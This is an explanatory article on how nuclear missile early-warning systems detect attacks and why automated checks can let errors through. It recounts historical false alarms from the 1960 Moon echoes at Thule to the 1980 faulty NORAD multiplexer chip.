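# AI in nuclear early-warning systems, and how automated error checks pass faulty systems

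## How a missile warning system works, and the two ways it can be wrong

A nuclear early-warning system is the set of sensors, computers, communication links and command posts that a state uses to detect and report a missile attack. The United States, Russia and China each operate one. It is the first part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the larger system through which a government receives warning of attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and transmits the order. American NC3 has perhaps 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on NC3.

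Computers have processed missile warnings since the first missile-warning radars went into service around 1960, and the armed forces that run these systems are now beginning to add artificial intelligence (AI) to them. Engineers also use software to detect corrupted messages, test new code, and try to prove that the code does what its designers asked. Any of these checks can miss an error, and the consequences depend on where in the warning chain that happens. The American chain is the best documented, because false alarms in 1979 and 1980 led the US Senate to publish an unusually full description of it.

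### From the rocket motor to the command post

The first sign of a missile attack is heat from the rocket motors, which burn for several minutes after launch. Satellites with infrared sensors detect the plumes, and ground radars track the missiles themselves once they rise above the radars' horizon. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes the sequence the US military expected in a Soviet attack. The satellites would report first. Within minutes of launch, the coastal PAVE PAWS radars would detect missiles fired from submarines. Several minutes later, the northern radars would detect intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) coming over the Arctic, and another radar would detect the ICBMs near the end of their flight.

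The system's layout has mostly stayed the same since then, though its equipment has changed. In September 2026 the US Space Force retired the last two satellites of the Defense Support Program, an infrared constellation first launched in 1970 (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). Satellites of its replacement, the Space-Based Infrared System, have been going into orbit since 2011, and a further generation is on the way. The main radars are in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and England.

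The 2011 operating instruction of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which commands American nuclear forces, sets out three steps for turning sensor readings into a warning: detection, discrimination and notification. The government released the instruction with redactions in 2018, and Hayes (2026) examined it in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*. Detection means picking out a launch against a background of aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites. Discrimination means using the missile's direction and location to work out whether it threatens anyone the United States wants to protect. Notification means sending the result to the command posts by data link or voice. An error in any of these steps can produce a wrong warning even when the sensors work perfectly.

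Ground software does much of this sorting. The Space Force is building a new ground system, FORGE, which processes the satellite data centrally. In *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, an article from the service's press office, Sodders quotes an officer on how staff can match a satellite detection with ground radar data. By early 2027, FORGE is due to support the squadron that provides strategic warning around the clock. The Missile Warning Center, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, combines the space and ground data. It also controls changes to the warning network and oversees its testing.

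In 1980 four command posts judged the result: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command in Colorado; Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and a reserve center in Maryland. The satellites and the PAVE PAWS radars sent data directly to all four posts. NORAD also sent the other three its own analysis of that data, so duty officers there could compare two separately computed displays when watching for submarine-launched missiles. Every other sensor sent its data only to NORAD, so for those sensors the other posts had only what NORAD's computers sent them.

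All this has to happen fast. An ICBM takes about 30 minutes to arrive. A missile from a submarine close to the coast might take half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on the command of nuclear forces. Hart and Goldwater pointed out that the submarine missiles could destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts, so the full system might work for less time than the ICBMs take to arrive.

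### Two sensors, different physics

The main safeguard against error in this chain is dual phenomenology, the rule that an attack should be confirmed by what the Congressional Research Service calls "two independent information sources using different physical principles". In practice, these are usually infrared and radar. A forest fire or a flash of sunlight can look like a rocket plume to an infrared sensor, but a radar aimed at the same region will detect nothing flying there. Space debris may look like a missile on radar, but it has no burning motor for the satellite to detect.

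Two sensors of the same kind do not satisfy the rule. STRATCOM also asks for "stereo" coverage of areas of interest, in which two infrared satellites view the same plume from different angles. This improves estimates of the missile's position and type. But both satellites measure heat, so a hot source that looks like a missile in one satellite's data may well look like one in the other's.

How strictly the United States applies the rule depends on the step. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, states that the US system triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems detect a threat. The Senate report describes a looser practice in 1980, when a single ambiguous detection was enough to bring the command posts together on a call. The two accounts are compatible if "alert" means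 the later, more serious steps, and the practice may also have tightened over 45 years. Either way, waiting for confirmation leaves less time for a decision, because the radar report comes minutes after the infrared one.

### Three levels of conference

In 1980, when a sensor reported a possible missile, the command posts held a conference, which could escalate through three levels. In a missile display conference, the duty officers at the four posts evaluated the data until the commander of NORAD judged whether a threat existed. If a threat seemed possible, more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, joined a threat assessment conference, and the participants could order protective steps like preparing aircraft for takeoff. A missile attack conference would bring in the President.

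Hart and Goldwater counted how often each took place.

| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 | 147 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The routine conferences dealt with harmless detections and with changes to the sensors that might produce odd readings. There were about four a day in 1979 and about twelve a day in the first half of 1980. A possible threat to North America came up roughly every five days in 1979 and every two or three days in the first half of 1980. None of these 147 possible threats was an attack. Real objects detected by the sensors led to two of the four threat assessment conferences, and computer errors led to the other two.

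These figures are evidence that the filtering worked, since staff dismissed thousands of detections at the lowest level. They also show how rarely the system has a real attack to report. A machine that always answered "no attack" would have been right for the whole 18 months and still been worthless. To find out whether a warning system would catch an attack, people have to measure its performance on something else, such as foreign test launches, space launches or simulations.

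Hayes notes that no comparable counts for recent years are public, but the workload has probably grown. He says crews at the Colorado base that operates the infrared satellites detect six to 20 missiles in an uneventful shift, and combatants in recent wars have fired hundreds in a day.

### False alarms, missed launches and the threshold

A warning system can be wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a warning of attack when there is none, and a missed launch is a real launch that the system fails to report. STRATCOM's instruction defines two similar errors. A "false report" is a released report of an event that did not happen or did not meet the criteria for release, and a "mission failure" is an event that met the criteria but that the operator did not release.

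The two errors are linked because harmless sources and real missiles can produce similar sensor readings. The 1980 satellites compared each infrared signature with those of earlier Soviet launches, but other things on the ground and in the atmosphere had similar signatures. A false track is a detection that resembles a missile in flight but is not one. Somebody has to set the detection threshold, which is how closely a reading must match a missile's to count as a detection.

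To illustrate the trade-off, suppose that software scores every hot spot on how closely it resembles a missile. Scores average 0 for harmless sources and 4 for real launches, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The software reports every hot spot that scores above the threshold.

| Threshold | False tracks per 100,000 harmless sources | Missed launches per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
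| 3 | about 135 | about 159 |
| 2 | about 2,300 | about 23 |
| 1 | about 15,900 | about 1 |

Lowering the threshold from 3 to 1 eliminates nearly all missed launches but multiplies false tracks by more than a hundred. No setting removes both errors, because the curves for real launches and false signals overlap. STRATCOM acknowledges in its instruction that the relationship between doing the job and producing anomalous reports can be adjusted, but that the potential for such reports "can never be eliminated". Hart and Goldwater called the balance a continuing problem.

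Adding a second sensor can reduce one type of error without increasing the other much. Suppose two sensors have the scores above, both are set at the low threshold of 1, and the system reports only what both detect. If their errors are independent, the chance that both detect a harmless source is 0.159 × 0.159, or about 2,500 in 100,000. That is close to the false-track rate of a single sensor set at 2, but the pair misses only about 3 in 1,000 launches instead of 23. This is the statistical case for dual phenomenology, and it depends on the errors being independent. If one faulty computer handles both feeds, or one unusual event disturbs both sensors, the two probabilities can't simply be multiplied, and the second confirmation adds much less than it appears to.

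The right threshold also depends on what the warning is for. Commanders in a region such as the Middle East may have only a few minutes to get troops under cover from a short-range missile, and taking shelter needlessly does little harm. STRATCOM provides them with what it calls "assured" warning, which prioritizes speed and allows more false reports. Warning of a nuclear attack on North America has to be "unambiguous". Hayes is skeptical of that requirement because real information usually arrives degraded. He also points out that both kinds of warning share satellites and ground stations.

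Human procedures involve the same trade-off. In peacetime, an operator in the regional system must take two separate actions to release a missile report, which guards against accidental release. In a crisis, the site commander may reduce this to one action.

### Why a false alarm is dangerous

False alarms are far more dangerous because the United States keeps the option of firing nuclear weapons after a warning of attack but before the enemy's warheads land. This option is called launch under attack, though many writers call it, or something close to it, launch on warning. American planners adopted it during the Cold War because they feared that a surprise attack could destroy the command system and the missiles in their silos before the country could retaliate.

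Under this option, a warning could become grounds for an irreversible act. The Congressional Research Service reports analysts' estimate that the President would have less than 10 minutes to take in the information and choose, after allowing for the time needed to detect and assess the attack and to carry out an order. It also quotes Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, who said that land-based missiles would fire within about two minutes of the order, which nobody could call back.

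Critics of prompt launch argue that the United States received several false warnings in the Cold War, and that a President who had acted on one within the 30 minutes would have started a nuclear war. They say that removing the option would make the President wait for better information. Defenders answer that nothing obliges a President to use the option, and that no President would read ambiguous signals as an all-out attack by Russia. The defenders are right that a warning does not launch anything by itself. But their argument covers only warnings that look ambiguous, and a false alarm that had passed every automated check, with two sensors apparently in agreement, would not look ambiguous to the people on the call.

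Missed launches are also dangerous. A government that doubts its sensors may feel pressure to act on weaker evidence, or to authorize more people in advance to launch. False alarms get more attention because they can start a war when no one has attacked.

### Russia and China

Russia uses the same two layers, infrared satellites and large ground radars. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) warned that both networks were breaking down and that this raised the risk of accidental war. In 2001, a fire at the satellite control center near Moscow cut contact with the satellites then in orbit. Failing sensors miss launches and also leave staff with less data to check a false alarm against. Russia has been replacing its Soviet-designed satellites since 2015.

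China's system is newer. The US Department of Defense assessed in December 2025 that China has several large radars and infrared satellites that would let it launch a counterstrike before an enemy's first warheads detonate. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) concludes that China has the hardware for dual phenomenology but probably does not require it. The evidence is indirect. Chinese military researchers write a good deal about merging data from many sensors into a single assessment, which can make it hard to tell afterwards whether infrared and radar each detected the missile. Richter and Tom also cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, which found that the Chinese writers worried mainly about missed detections, while American military analysts worried more about false ones. Richter and Tom concede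 that outsiders cannot judge China's launch rules with high confidence, and published engineering papers are a weak guide to what a duty officer must do.

### Specifications, checks and false passes

Whether a warning system contains an error depends on what it was meant to do, which is written down in its specification. For example, the specification might require the system to report, within a set number of seconds, any infrared source that exceeds a given brightness and moves as a missile would. Verification means checking that the system meets its specification. Engineers can do this by testing the system, inspecting its code, or using formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that the program meets the specification under stated assumptions.

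A false pass is a check that reports no error in a system, message or program that contains one. It is much like a missed launch, because a check is also a detector with a threshold. Engineers can make a check more lenient so that it holds up fewer genuine warnings, but it will then let more faults through. A false pass can lead to a false alarm, if a corrupted message gets through, or to a missed warning, if a broken filter passes its tests and then discards signs of a real launch.

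A system can also meet its specification and still mislead the people who use it. STRATCOM's instruction rates a sensor system's coverage as green when it covers at least 75 percent of the area from which a threat could come. Software that computes this rating correctly will therefore show green even when nearly a quarter of the area is uncovered. Verification will find no fault in the software, but a commander may wrongly take green to mean that the whole area is covered.

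In an older, rule-based warning program, people wrote the rules. Saltini and colleagues describe systems that raise an alert when the data exceed preset thresholds, for instance for a heat signature or a ballistic trajectory. A reviewer can find the threshold in the code and compare it with the specification. A trained model, which is what most people now mean by AI, gets its behavior from examples. Developers give it many labeled recordings of launches and of harmless sources, and an automatic procedure adjusts thousands or millions of internal numbers until the model's answers mostly match the labels. The model may separate the two groups better than any rule a person could write. But no line of its code states what counts as a missile, so developers rely mainly on testing it on further examples, and a good score is evidence of how well it handles launches that resemble those examples.

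## False alarms in which a real signal was misread

Engineers who write rules for a warning system have to foresee what else might look like a missile. In five known false alarms between 1960 and 1995, working sensors detected something real that the designers had not foreseen, or that nobody could identify at first. The causes were the rising Moon, a falling rocket body, Soviet missiles on a training flight, sunlight on clouds and a research rocket. The alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, by contrast, began inside NORAD's computers.

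### The Moon over Greenland, 1960

In the late 1950s the US Air Force began building a chain of radars, the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), to detect Soviet ICBMs coming over the Arctic. The first site, at Thule in Greenland, began operating around 1 October 1960. Its four antennas, each larger than a football field, projected two flat fans of radar energy at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon. A rising missile would pass through the lower fan and then the upper one, and a computer would estimate its path and impact area from the echoes.

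On 5 October, the Moon rose into the lower fan. *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified Air Force history by Ray, reports that the echoes triggered alarm level five, then the highest, at NORAD's headquarters. The Moon reached the upper fan about 20 minutes later, whereas a missile would have made the same crossing in a minute or two. The computer never predicted an impact point, so NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a study for the Department of Defense by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, gives much the same account and adds that Strategic Air Command also treated it as false.

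A radar calculates distance from the time between sending a pulse and receiving its echo. The system had to detect missiles at 4,800 kilometers. An echo from that distance returns in about 0.03 seconds, so a radar with that range can send some 30 pulses a second and still match each echo to its pulse. The Moon is about 384,400 kilometers away, 80 times as far, and its echo took 2.6 seconds. By then the radar had sent dozens more pulses. If the computer timed the echo from the latest one, it would get a distance well within the normal range, which could explain why the software did not discard the echo as too distant. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* reports that the echoes looked just like those from much nearer missiles on the radar screens.

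The eventual remedy supports this explanation. *Radars for the Detection and Tracking of Ballistic Missiles, Satellites, and Planets* (Stone and Banner, 2000) recounts that a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory went to Thule that December, where one member realized that the radar could change frequency about every two seconds. By the time an echo came back from the Moon, the receiver would be tuned to another frequency, while a missile's echo would nearly always return before the change. This technique would have been unnecessary if the computer could have determined the true distance. The contractor, the Radio Corporation of America, had proposed a different test, based on the lowest point of an object's calculated orbit, but that test would have failed to screen out some of the Moon echoes.

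Accounts of what people did that day vary. According to Stone and Banner, NORAD had to confirm the warning by telephone with the radar site before it could alert the President or the bombers. An Air Force captain at Thule asked for time to check the radar. He briefly stopped transmitting in the direction the alarms were coming from, and when the echoes stopped too, he concluded that they came from the Moon. The test ruled out electrical interference, but a missile's echoes would also have stopped, so he must have identified the Moon some other way. Stone and Banner also date the alarm to 6 September, before the site was operating, so the October date in the two official histories is more likely to be right.

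Time describes "a frantic flap" across the continent, with bombers waiting on the runways. *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), from the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, says people quickly understood the report to be false. In a much later retelling by the journalist Annie Jacobsen, NORAD's deputy commander asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was and learned he was in New York. The question would have been sensible, but neither official history mentions it.

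Some accounts also give a probability for the attack. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, writes that the signals indicated a massive attack "with a certainty of 99.9 percent", but gives no source for the figure. Neither official history gives a percentage in its account of the alarm. If a display did show 99.9 percent, it cannot have been a sound estimate of the chance of an attack, because the same computer could not calculate where a single warhead would land.

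Wright says that nobody considered Moon echoes when designing the system. The Air Force had required in 1957 that it reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric effects, so the designers had thought about natural echoes. Lincoln Laboratory, one of the organizations that designed the system, also knew that radio signals bounce off the Moon. In June 1959, its radar site in Massachusetts had used the Moon to relay a recorded greeting from President Eisenhower to the Canadian prime minister. The radar at that site was the development model for the BMEWS tracking radars, but nobody had turned this knowledge into a rule for the warning computer. Philosophers of computing later used the case to argue about what it means to call a program correct.

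A spending limit also contributed to the false alarm. The original plan for Thule included tracking radars, which could lock onto a single object and so reduce the rate of false alarms, but the Air Force opened the site without any to stay under the limit. Construction of the first tracking radar began in October 1960, the month of the alarm, and testing lasted until the end of 1961.

Other false alarms followed as soon as engineers had dealt with those caused by the Moon. Ray attributes some to electrical noise from vehicles driving near the antennas and from test equipment used to maintain the receivers. After these alarms, the Air Force fitted the vehicles with suppression kits and moved the test equipment into shielded rooms. Satellites and their fragments then set off alarms in both fans, at the Alaskan site as well as Thule, until engineers installed another modification in July 1961.

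### A falling rocket body, 1979

Space debris caused another false alarm on 3 October 1979, at a radar built to detect missiles launched from submarines. At four that morning, the Pentagon's command center telephoned William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. In a memo that day, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that one of three radars on the West Coast had indicated a submarine missile launch "with high confidence". The missile was predicted to land in the sea 150 nautical miles off Oregon.

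The rules required the duty officer to move to a more serious conference call, which would have included Brzezinski, the Secretary of Defense and General David Jones, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The officer considered it but rightly held off, because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom found it "a very chilling experience" to hear NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system while he wondered how to use the four or five minutes that remained.

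He also mentioned that a few weeks earlier another radar had reported a track with high confidence. The track was accurate, but the object was space debris falling out of orbit. "High confidence" in these reports meant at most that the equipment was working properly and following a real object. A listener woken at four in the morning could easily take it to mean that an attack was likely.

The cause of the October alarm is less certain than most retellings suggest. Two days after the alarm, Odom (1979) reported no evidence of a malfunction in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch*. He wrote that a decaying Soviet space object could have caused the alarm, but further investigation had made this look less likely. The radar's software was supposed to distinguish such objects from missiles. He expected that the cause might never be known.

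*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, does give a cause. It states that the radar, at Mount Hebo in Oregon, picked up a rocket body in low orbit that was close to decay, and generated a false report of a launch and impact. The National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* also attributes the alarm to an incoming space object. GAO had more time than Odom and could draw on Air Force reviews, so its explanation is probably right, though it does not explain what settled the doubts of 5 October. If it is right, the software failed to make the very distinction it was designed to make.

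A rocket body in its last moments of flight is hard to tell from a warhead because both are on paths that end at the ground. A computer can usually tell a satellite in a stable orbit from a missile by extending the satellite's path, which never reaches the ground.

The Air Force replaced the Mount Hebo radar with a PAVE PAWS radar in California. Odom's second memo already describes the replacement as planned, so it was not a direct response to the alarm. GAO concluded that such errors could happen again even with new equipment, because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions".

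### Soviet training launches, 1980

The alarm of March 1980 involved real Soviet missiles. According to GAO, the Soviet military launched four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of troop training. Such launches were not unusual, but the early track of one missile left open the possibility that it would land in the United States.

Early in a missile's flight, a computer has only a short stretch of track to work from, and a small difference in speed or direction greatly changes where the missile lands. The computer therefore predicts a wide area, which NORAD called a threat fan, and narrows it as the missile flies on. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that the fan in this case included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The missiles were actually heading for the Kamchatka peninsula, which lies northeast of the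 Kurils, in the general direction of North America.

NORAD and the Pentagon's command center called a threat assessment conference at 9:32 p.m. Washington time on 14 March (GAO gives the date as 15 March). By then Strategic Air Command had already changed its readiness, and the airborne command post, an aircraft from which leaders could direct a nuclear war, had started to roll. Five minutes later, the officers established that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, and the conference ended. Odom thought the conference was prudent, though it might have been avoided. He wrote of two missiles where GAO counts four, perhaps because only two were relevant to the decision to call the conference.

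No design assumption clearly failed here. The fan accurately reflected the uncertainty in the computer's prediction, which was resolved within a few minutes. The rule requiring a conference when an impact on North America is possible also seems reasonable. GAO writes, a page after its list of incidents, that the Mount Hebo radar caused the March alert. This is probably a mistake, because Mount Hebo is in Oregon, thousands of miles from the Kurils, and Wainstein and colleagues put the range of that family of coastal radars at about 750 nautical miles.

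According to the National Security Archive, Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued that the false alerts of 1979 and 1980 could have had worse results if Soviet missile tests had happened at the same time. In March 1980, the Soviet military launched missiles that looked threatening for a few minutes. Less than three months later, a faulty component at NORAD generated false reports of an attack. If the two had coincided, officers checking the false reports would have found some real missiles in flight.

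### Sunlight on clouds, 1983

The best-known false alarm of the Cold War was Soviet. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers at a command center near Moscow reported that the United States had launched an ICBM, then reported four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Air Defense Forces, judged the warning to be false, and no missiles arrived.

The reports came from a new system of infrared satellites called Oko. The satellites flew in elongated orbits that carried them high above the northern hemisphere, where they moved slowly and could watch the American missile fields for hours. Sunlit clouds are bright in the infrared, so the designers had the satellites view the fields at a shallow angle, near the edge of the Earth. A rising missile would then appear against the blackness of space.

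This arrangement usually kept reflected sunlight away from the sensor, but it failed when sunlight struck high clouds at a low angle and reflected toward the satellite. This happened over North Dakota, where it was afternoon, just after midnight Moscow time. The satellite's shallow view, which normally protected the sensor, put it in the path of the glare. The alignment was rare because it depended on the season, the hour, the height of the clouds and the satellite's place in its orbit.

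Petrov recalled that the computer gave its warning the highest reliability rating, and that the message passed through 30 layers of verification suspiciously fast. A hypothetical example shows why neither the rating nor the verification was much evidence of an attack. Suppose a program considers only two explanations for a bright spot, a missile or ordinary background noise. A missile produces such a spot 90 percent of the time, and noise produces one 0.09 percent of the time. If the program initially treats the two explanations as equally likely, the spot makes a missile 1,000 times as likely as noise, and the program displays 99.9 percent confidence in a missile.

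Now suppose that sunlit clouds can produce the same spot as reliably as a missile, and that the necessary alignments are 100 times as common as attacks. The true chance of an attack is then about 1 percent. The program still displays 99.9 percent, because clouds are not among its possible explanations. That figure measures how much better a missile fits the data than noise does, and it would be equally high for anything else that resembled a missile. More layers of verification don't help if each one makes the same comparison, but dual phenomenology does, because sunlit clouds would not look like a missile on radar.

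Petrov's reasons for doubt came mostly from outside the satellite system. He had learned to expect a massive American first strike, so an opening attack with five missiles made little sense. He also did not fully trust the new satellites. After several minutes, the ground radars still had not detected anything, although they could not detect missiles beyond the horizon and so could not immediately confirm or rule out an attack. Even so, he said in 2013 that he had never been sure the alarm was false. Soviet engineers later addressed the fault by comparing the readings with those of a satellite in geostationary orbit, which stays above one point on the equator and observes the same clouds from another angle. This comparison would catch this kind of glare, though both satellites still measured heat.

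Experts disagree about how close the alarm came to causing a launch. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, called it the closest the United States had come to accidental nuclear war. He believed that Soviet leaders would have chosen to retaliate if they had been told an attack was under way and had a couple of minutes to decide. He also described the whole Soviet system that autumn as expecting an attack. Pavel Podvig, a historian of Russian nuclear forces, agrees that Petrov did the right thing but doubts that his report could have led directly to a launch. At least three layers of assessment and decision stood above Petrov's command center, and in Podvig's view the Soviet Union would have fired only after nuclear explosions on its own territory.

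Declassified documents support the first part of Blair's argument. National Security Archive (2018) published a speech from Ukrainian KGB archives in which Yuri Andropov, then the KGB's chairman, made it the agency's main objective not to miss signs that the enemy was preparing a nuclear strike. By September 1983 Andropov was the Soviet leader. Other records in the collection confirm that senior figures in the military, the intelligence services and the ruling Politburo feared a Western first strike that year, to varying degrees. But their fear doesn't show that they would have launched missiles on one satellite warning. In 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations said that any decision to launch required confirmation from several systems, though a government has an obvious interest in saying so.

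Podvig's account of the procedure seems the stronger of the two, since Petrov's superiors would have seen as plainly as he did that radar had not confirmed the warning. But it describes how the system was supposed to work, and nobody can know how frightened leaders would have behaved. Much of the story also depends on the memories of Petrov and his former commander, Yuri Votintsev, who first made it public in the 1990s. Accounts differ even on whether Petrov passed the first warning to his superiors.

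### The Norwegian research rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Russian radar crews detected a large rocket rising off the coast of Norway on a path like that of a Trident missile launched from an American submarine. A single missile was less reassuring than the small number reported in the 1983 false alarm, because military planners on both sides had considered an attack that began with one warhead exploding at high altitude to blind the other side's radars before the main salvo.

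Norway had notified Russia of the rocket launch in advance, but the notice did not reach the radar crews. The notification procedure's designers had assumed that a message to the government would reach the officers on duty. The radar worked, and by tracking the rocket, the crews established within minutes that it was heading out to sea, away from Russia. By then the warning had reached President Boris Yeltsin. He said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, the portable terminal that connects the president with his commanders, for the first time.

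Blair treated this as a close call. He and two colleagues wrote in 1997 that senior officers had needed about eight minutes to rule out a threat, which left only a few minutes before the deadline for responding to an attack. Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian arms control negotiator, was calmer, arguing that same year that the Russian command system had worked as intended. The two positions are partly compatible, because a system can follow its procedure correctly and still use up most of the available time assessing a rocket that Norway had announced. No public evidence shows that Yeltsin was preparing to order a launch, and activating the briefcase let him consult his commanders without committing him to anything.

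Because the failure was in communication, the remedy was to share launch information more reliably. In 2000, the United States and Russia agreed to set up a joint center in Moscow where their officers would exchange warning data on missile and space launches, but it never opened.

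## False alarms that began inside the computers

During the false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, American satellites and radars worked normally and detected no attack. The false reports of missiles originated in NORAD's computers, or in the messages those computers sent to other command posts.

Both faults arose in the 427M system, which processed warnings inside Cheyenne Mountain. GAO reported that it had 84 computers and more than 10 million program instructions. NORAD began using it in 1979 but did not expect it to reach "initial operational capability", the formal milestone for a working system, until November 1981, five years late. So developers were still testing the system while duty officers relied on it for live warnings.

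### A simulated attack on live screens, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon's command center showed a mass Soviet missile attack. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, explained to President Carter in a memo attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) that a test scenario had accidentally entered NORAD's live warning display. The computers then automatically sent the warning to command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain, as they would have in a real attack.

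Programmers design test scenarios to resemble an attack, so officers had little reason to doubt the tracks on the screen. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that the display matched an all-out strike on command centers, bombers and land-based missiles. Brown conceded that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the alarm was false.

Within about a minute, officers at all three posts noticed that the satellites were transmitting normally but showed no launches. The radars were also working and had detected no submarine missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 approaching. The Pentagon's command center called a threat assessment conference, and its members judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

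By the end of the incident, ten fighters had taken off, as had the President's airborne command post, without him aboard. Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown had reason to play the incident down, but he was writing within two weeks of it to Carter, who could check what he said, so his account is probably more reliable.

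NORAD was using the attack software to test the 427M computers, and the simulated attack somehow moved from the test to the regular warning display. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape, and many retellings still say so, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion.

How it did so remains unknown. NORAD had an Operations Review Board investigate, much as a board would investigate an aircraft accident. The board spent four months on testing and analysis and ran its last test on 14 February 1980. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported that the board could not reproduce the precise failure of the Message Generator Recorder, the device involved. He left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both, but wrote that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repetition.

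Brown had gone further in November, telling Carter that the possibility of a recurrence "has been eliminated". NORAD had forbidden anyone to connect the test computer to the main system without advance coordination and warning to everyone concerned. The rule still allowed connections, so it depended on people following the procedure. Completely separating two computers can work even if nobody knows how data passed between them, because it removes every path.

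A fully separate test system would have been safer. NORAD officials later told Senator Hart that they had asked for one before the alarm and been refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, NORAD built a working equivalent of the 427M system at a separate site in Colorado Springs for $16 million. It began operating on 29 September 1980, nearly eleven months after the alarm.

The incident also embarrassed the White House. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent Carter a message complaining that reportedly neither the President nor the Secretary of Defense had been told about it. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom dismissed the message as the start of a propaganda campaign. But Carter had a similar complaint. According to the notes to the State Department's *National Security Policy*, he wrote on Brown's memo that the mistake was serious and "should have been reported to me immediately".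 Brzezinski's deputy, David Aaron, found the explanation so vague that he could not tell what had happened.

### Stray 2s, May and June 1980

The next fault was in the equipment that sent NORAD's warnings to other command posts. NORAD continuously sent the posts a message so that they could confirm that the lines were open. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. Hart and Goldwater explain that a faulty chip in a communications device, the multiplexer, replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random, in different parts of the message and for different command posts.

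The chip was a 74175, a common type that stores four bits. In binary, 2 differs from 0 by a single bit, so one bad output could have changed a 0 to a 2. One wrong digit was enough to turn a routine line test into a report of nuclear attack.

The fault appeared on three days. The table combines Brown's account to Carter, *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), with a NORAD timeline in the National Security Archive's *3/6 June False Indications*.

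| Date | Strategic Air Command | Pentagon | Reserve center, Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 2,020 missiles, for six seconds | Nothing | 9,000 missiles, about as briefly |
| 3 June | 2, then 200 submarine missiles; later 2,020 ICBMs | 200 submarine missiles, then 220 ICBMs | Nothing |
| 6 June | 2,000 ICBMs | 6 missiles | 2,020 missiles |

NORAD's own warning screen showed no missiles on any of these days, because its data arrived by another route. If another post telephoned to ask about an attack, NORAD's officers could say that they had detected nothing, but they had no display that showed them the false message they were sending to the other posts.

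The display on 28 May was so brief that nobody raised an alert, though NORAD began a technical investigation. The incident of 3 June lasted more than half an hour. At about 2:26 a.m. in Washington, Strategic Air Command's screen showed two submarine missiles, and 18 seconds later the number jumped. The command's officers called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. Within about two minutes, the duty officer still ordered the bomber and tanker crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. Brown explained that the command did this even when it knew the data were ambiguous, so that the aircraft could escape if the attack was real.

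The screen then cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed on board. Six minutes after the first warning, the screen showed 2,020 ICBMs. Six minutes after that, a screen at the Pentagon showed 200 submarine-launched missiles. The Pentagon duty officer called a missile display conference, the lowest of the three conference levels, and soon his screen showed 220 ICBMs that had supposedly already hit their targets.

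Officers gave investigators three reasons for concluding within minutes that the warnings were false: the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing very different numbers.

The alert continued even though NORAD had judged the data false. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, which Hart and Goldwater describe as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. This explanation seems generous, because such conferences were meant for assessing possible threats, and NORAD had already ruled this one out. The conference also set off further precautions. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack, and it stayed in the air for several hours. The conference ended 32 minutes after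 the first false display, and Strategic Air Command ended its alert a minute later.

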